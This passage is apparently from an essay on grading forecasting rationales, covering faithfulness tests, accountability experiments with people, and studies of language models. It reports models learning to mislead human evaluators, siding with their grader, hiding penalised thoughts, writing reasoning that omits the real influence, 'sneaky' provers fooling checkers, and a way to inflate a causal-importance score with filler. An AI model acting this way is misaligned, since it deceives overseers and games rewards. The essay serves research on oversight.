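|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the passage from the reasoning | Answer changes | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same |
| Remove the real reason from the evidence | Answer and stated reasons change | Answer changes, added passage stays | Answer changes, stated reasons stay |
| Give the judge different tastes | Only the wording changes | Added features change | Stated reasons change |

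It is easy to delete a passage from a language model's reasoning and have the model answer again from the remaining text. With people, organisers can ask for a forecast before and after the rationale is written. If the forecast never changes, writing the rationale did not improve it, though the forecaster may have done the thinking beforehand.

These tests can mislead. If a forecaster has two good reasons and either would be enough, deleting one leaves the answer unchanged even though both were real. The opposite error is also possible. A language model's answer depends on the text it has already written, so planting a false base rate there may change the answer even if the model would have reached its original answer without any base rate.

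The first two tests show only faithfulness, which is whether the stated reasoning matches the real reasoning. A rationale can be unfaithful through carelessness, even with no judge involved, so calling it performative also requires evidence that the judge's preferences shaped it.

### When the outcome score discourages performance

Whether an outcome score restrains performance depends on what the performance does to the answer. Suppose a performative passage raises the judge's grade by g and lowers the expected accuracy score by h. Under a weighted sum, it pays whenever

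w·g > (1 − w)·h

With w = 0.3 and g = 0.1, the passage raises the total reward unless it lowers accuracy by more than 0.043. Under the Brier score, moving an honest forecast by about 21 percentage points lowers expected accuracy by that much.

Decoration added after the forecaster has chosen a number takes time but doesn't reduce accuracy. Since h = 0 in this case, decoration that improves the judge's grade raises the reward at any weight above zero. A product or a gate doesn't solve this, because a better grade still raises the reward for a right answer. The outcome score therefore discourages writing for the judge only when it makes the answer worse.

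### People who know what the judge wants

People often change their stated views to suit their audience. Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, describes an early experiment in which Tetlock asked people to take positions on controversial social issues. Participants who knew their audience's views shifted towards those views, while those who did not know wrote private notes that showed more complex thinking.

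In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect, do not know that audience's views, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. A blended reward with a published rubric fails the second condition, since forecasters know what the judges like. Asking for the rationale after the forecast is locked risks failing the third. Sluga's review calls the usual response to such pressure defensive bolstering, where people look for arguments to support a decision they have already made.

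The best-known experiments on accountability and learning avoided these problems. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011), students predicted the popularity of mobile phones designed for elderly people from features such as colour and shape, and learned the true score after each prediction. The process group expected to explain in an interview how they had made their predictions, and their evaluation depended on that explanation. The outcome group's evaluation depended only on accuracy.

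In the simpler version of the task, each feature added a fixed number of points. In the configural version, the score depended only on the combination of features. A phone with all three relevant features scored about 1, the same as a phone with none, while a phone with only one of them could score 7. Students could solve the simpler version by working out a rule, but the configural version favoured remembering individual phones.

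In the first study, 131 students made 120 predictions each. The process group was significantly more accurate on the simpler task, but the groups did not differ significantly on the configural one. The pattern was the same in a second study of 87 students. On the simpler task, where scores ran from 0 to 10, the typical error was 2.46 for the process group and 2.73 for the outcome group. In a third study, 86 students did only the simpler task, and the errors were 1.38 and 1.71, respectively.

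Process accountability mainly helped students who were less inclined or less able to reason analytically. In the second study, it improved the predictions of students who scored low on a test of abstract reasoning but not of those who scored high. The same split appeared in the third study, which used a questionnaire about thinking style. Having to explain apparently led some students to look for a rule that others would have looked for anyway.

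The demand for an explanation improved the predictions themselves, which is the opposite of performative reasoning. But explaining did not help on the configural task, which depends more on recognising an unusual combination of circumstances than on adding up separate factors. Forecasting the next election or war may be that kind of task. Patil and colleagues wrote in their 2014 review that outcome accountability improved performance on the configural task, but neither study that included this task found a significant difference.

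Later evidence for process accountability is weaker. Sluga repeated the simpler task with students from the same university's subject pool, and one of the original researchers checked the materials. The process group again did better, but by about half as much, and the result was compatible with no effect. That group was also somewhat better at describing how the features affected popularity. A separate study, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017), found what its title states. It also cites earlier work in which people who had to justify their process used more information, but more often considered irrelevant information. A rationale that discusses more factors may therefore look thorough without being more accurate.

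### Conformity and deviation

The students in those experiments had to find their own rule, but many organisations already have an approved one. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) studied how people use such rules in a task where they learned to make predictions from several imperfect clues. Process accountability led people to stick too closely to the rules, while outcome accountability led them to stray too far.

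Suppose an approved rule picks the right one of two outcomes 70% of the time, and nobody can predict when it will fail. Someone who always follows it is right 70% of the time. Someone who follows it in a random 70% of cases and goes against it in the rest is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. People paid for results may do this because each failure looks like something a cleverer forecaster could have predicted. But if conditions change and the rule is right only 40% of the time, people who keep following it do worse than chance, when reversing it would make them right 60% of the time.

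Two further studies by Patil, Tetlock and Mellers found that group norms that focused people on themselves reduced the excessive conformity caused by process accountability, and norms that focused them on others reduced the excessive deviation caused by outcome accountability. In two other laboratory experiments, reported in *Systemic incongruity*, Patil (2014) similarly found that combining collectivist values with outcome accountability, or individualist values with process accountability, helped limit both errors.

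Patil also surveyed working supervisors. Those in organisations with collectivist values and process accountability preferred employees who conformed, while those in organisations with individualist values and outcome accountability preferred employees who deviated. Supervisors in organisations with mixed combinations had no clear preference. The survey is observational, but it suggests that judges' tastes partly reflect the organisation they work in. Replacing judges with others from the same culture may therefore reproduce the same bias.

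A forecaster who conforms excessively to an approved rule and says so has given their real reason, and removing the rule would change their answer. This differs from performative reasoning, so tests of faithfulness would miss it. An outcome score can counter it, because following a bad rule lowers accuracy, but only if the forecaster cares enough about that part of the reward. Patil and colleagues warned in the 2014 review that people with conflicting goals often concentrate on one and neglect the other.

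The review also describes managers' fear that process accountability will lead to "cosmetic compliance". A school can appear to use the best teaching methods without doing so, and an intelligence analyst can appear to follow the standards for weighing evidence, just to satisfy whoever is judging them. The Good Judgment Project's process group may have done a milder version of this, since its comments persuaded more readers but were no more likely to help them.

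### Whether a model's stated reasons drive its forecast

Researchers can run these tests much more directly on language models. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast events from news articles. For 354 questions, they removed one article at a time and had the model forecast again. They checked whether the forecast changed and whether the written reasoning changed more than it normally does between attempts.

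When an article was removed, the change in the forecast was only weakly correlated with the change in the reasoning (0.22). Of 1,303 removals, 460 moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance, so the article seemed to influence the forecast with no sign of it in the text.

The 23% figure is rough. Each forecast was an average of only three attempts, so some of the movement was probably random. For example, if single attempts varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, two averages of three would differ by more than 5 points about half the time even with identical articles. Sarfati and colleagues also measured changes in the text by comparing words and characters, which can miss a small edit that reverses an argument or count a change of wording as a change of reasoning.

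The second experiment added evidence instead of removing it. For each of 489 questions, another model wrote a misleading article, and the researchers placed it among the real ones. The forecaster followed the article and cited it on 81% of questions. It mentioned the article but did not follow it on 15%, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

The model was therefore mostly open about the false article, but it still reasoned poorly, because it accepted almost any plausible article as strong evidence. A judge who saw only the rationale would find a relevant, properly cited source and might give the rationale a good grade. Faithful reasoning can still be bad, so a judge needs to assess both faithfulness and quality.

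Sarfati and colleagues also tested how much reasoning a larger version of the model needed. They compared its immediate answer, given without reasoning, with its most common answer after reasoning. The two matched on 67% of the main test questions and on 64% and 56% of two sets from a different news source. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

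Reasoning changed the model's answer on about a third of the questions, and it usually concentrated the model's probability on the leading candidate. But a reader who takes the text as an account of how the model chose its answer will often be wrong, because the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning.

The researchers also trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A probe predicted which way a forecast would move in 84% of cases across the two experiments, and in 79% of the cases where removing an article left the text unchanged. The probes were also better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities. When the model stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. This doesn't prove that the model had a better estimate than the one it stated, since the researchers trained the probes on which answers turned out to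 be right. But probes could help organisers decide which rationales to investigate.

None of this shows that a judge caused the gap between reasons and forecasts, because the developers trained the forecaster on outcomes that a program could check, not on how good its reasoning looked. Yu and colleagues also trained puzzle-solving models on outcomes alone, and those models often wrote reasoning that had little effect on their answers. They found that if a model's reasoning on a task was clear enough to check before training, it tended to be clear afterwards too, with a correlation of 0.62.

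A study of performative reasoning therefore needs a baseline. If a model trained with a judge leaves out the real influence in 23% of cases, and so does a copy trained on outcomes alone, the judge has made no difference. Researchers could repeat the article-removal experiment on copies trained with different weights on the judged score. If the share of hidden influences rose with the weight, that would be direct evidence that the judge was causing the problem.

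### Models that learned to persuade

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) provides the best-known evidence that models can learn to please evaluators instead of answering correctly. Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards based on human approval, then gave people only a few minutes per item to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training made the models more convincing but not more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

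The models were weak by current standards, so the size of the effect is now mainly of historical interest. The reward also had no separate outcome score (w = 1 in the notation used here), so a model could argue persuasively for a wrong answer and earn approval without penalty. A reliable check of the answer would have reduced the reward for those arguments, but a model could still have used the same style to defend right answers.

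*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), a later study by Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether training makes a model more likely to do what its grader wants. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted.

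This resembles the test of giving the judge different tastes, and it is better evidence about motive than an unfaithful rationale. If a model follows the grader's wishes when they conflict with everyone else's, carelessness is a poor explanation. But the run included no safety training, so the results may not describe released models, and siding with a grader is not the same as writing false reasons for it to read. The study does suggest that a model can learn about its grader in general, as well as which phrases earn marks.

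### Leaving private reasoning ungraded

One remedy is to let the model reason privately and grade only an explanation written afterwards. DeepSeek did something similar with R1, grading helpfulness only on the final summary. The model then has no incentive to make its private reasoning impress the grader. This matters because OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for bad thoughts can teach it to hide them.

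The outcome score keeps the private reasoning useful whenever the model needs it to get the answer right. It has no such effect on the explanation, which comes after the answer and cannot change it. In the formula above, h is zero for every sentence of the explanation, so the outcome score does not discourage the model from writing the explanation to impress the judge.

Human forecasters already work this way, since nobody grades their private thoughts. The experiments on known audiences show that they still write what the reader wants. Leaving the thinking ungraded protects it, but the writer can still decorate the explanation or substitute other reasons for the real ones.

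Ungraded reasoning can also become hard to read, drifting into shorthand or a mixture of languages, as R1-Zero's did. Auditors then can't compare it with the explanation. While the private reasoning remains readable, organisers can compare a sample of it with the explanations. They should keep the results out of the reward, because using them would mean grading the private reasoning.

### Rewarding reasoning that a checker can follow

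Another approach is to reward explanations that help a checker reach the right verdict. In a prover–verifier game, one model writes solutions and a weaker model checks them. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They rewarded the writer for convincing the checker of correct solutions in a "helpful" role and of incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. They then trained the checker on solutions from both roles, using the known answers as labels.

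The helpful solutions became easier for people to check in limited time, while the sneaky ones became harder to catch. However, a model trained only to be correct solved more problems than one whose solutions also had to be easy to check.

Here the outcome score does limit how much the reasoning is written for the judge. It identifies convincing arguments that led to wrong answers, and the checker trains on them in the next round. This protects only against the kinds of trick that the sneaky writer finds. Decoration in a correct solution can also survive, because the checker isn't trained to mark it down.

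The method would work less well for forecasting. When a sound argument supports a 70% forecast, the event still fails to happen three times in ten, and in those cases the checker would learn to score the argument lower. Training on many similar questions would average out some of this noise, but the checker would need far more examples than it does in mathematics.

Yu and colleagues tested two blended rewards that resemble this game but are simpler. One rewarded sufficiency, meaning whether a checker could get the answer from the reasoning alone. Deleting the answer from the text before the checker reads it does not stop a model from hinting at it, for example by writing "half of 24" instead of 12.

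The other reward was for causal importance, or how much the answer depends on the written text. It targets performative reasoning directly, because text that doesn't affect the answer gets no reward. It also takes more compute, because a program has to cut each response at every tenth of its length and measure the probability of the answer each time.

However, the formula can be exploited, because it averages over the length of the text and so gives more credit when the decisive step comes late. Suppose a solution has ten lines and the answer becomes certain at line 5. Cutting the text after any of the first four lines removes the answer, so the score is 4/10 = 0.4, out of a maximum of 1. Adding ten lines of filler at the start raises the score to 14/20 = 0.7. Yu and colleagues did not report that their models exploited this, but they found that reasoning that grew longer also tended to score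 higher. Deleting one passage at a time would expose the filler, but it would require many more trials.

Neither reward measures whether the reasoning is true. A model could rely entirely on a false base rate and state it clearly enough for any checker to follow. The outcome score still has to penalise that mistake.

### Rewarding honesty separately

OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) separates the reward for admitting a fault from the reward for the answer. After answering, the model writes a confession that reports whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A judge grades the confession only for honesty, and that grade does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that took a shortcut loses no reward by admitting it.

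In the study, the model usually confessed when it had broken its instructions. It sometimes failed to, often because it had not recognised the fault. A confession can report only the shortcuts and influences that the model is aware of. A model may have been unaware of an article's influence when removing the article changed the forecast but not the reasoning.

The confession is designed not to constrain the answer. If the original reward favours decorative reasoning, the model can add it, score higher, and then truthfully admit that it was decoration. The reasoning written for the judge still appears alongside the outcome score, but the reader now has a warning. Deducting marks for what the model admits would give it a reason to stop admitting things.

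A confession also needs a judge who can tell whether it is true. If the model confesses to breaking an instruction, the judge can often check by comparing the answer with the request. For a forecast, the judge would need to know which article changed the number and which paragraphs came after the model had settled on it. The judge cannot learn this from the text alone, but can sometimes learn it from the tests described above. Organisers could remove an article that the model says it ignored and see whether the forecast stays the same, or delete a paragraph that it says was essential and see whether the forecast changes, then grade the confession on the result. This would take several extra forecasts for each confession, so they would probably have to check only a random sample.
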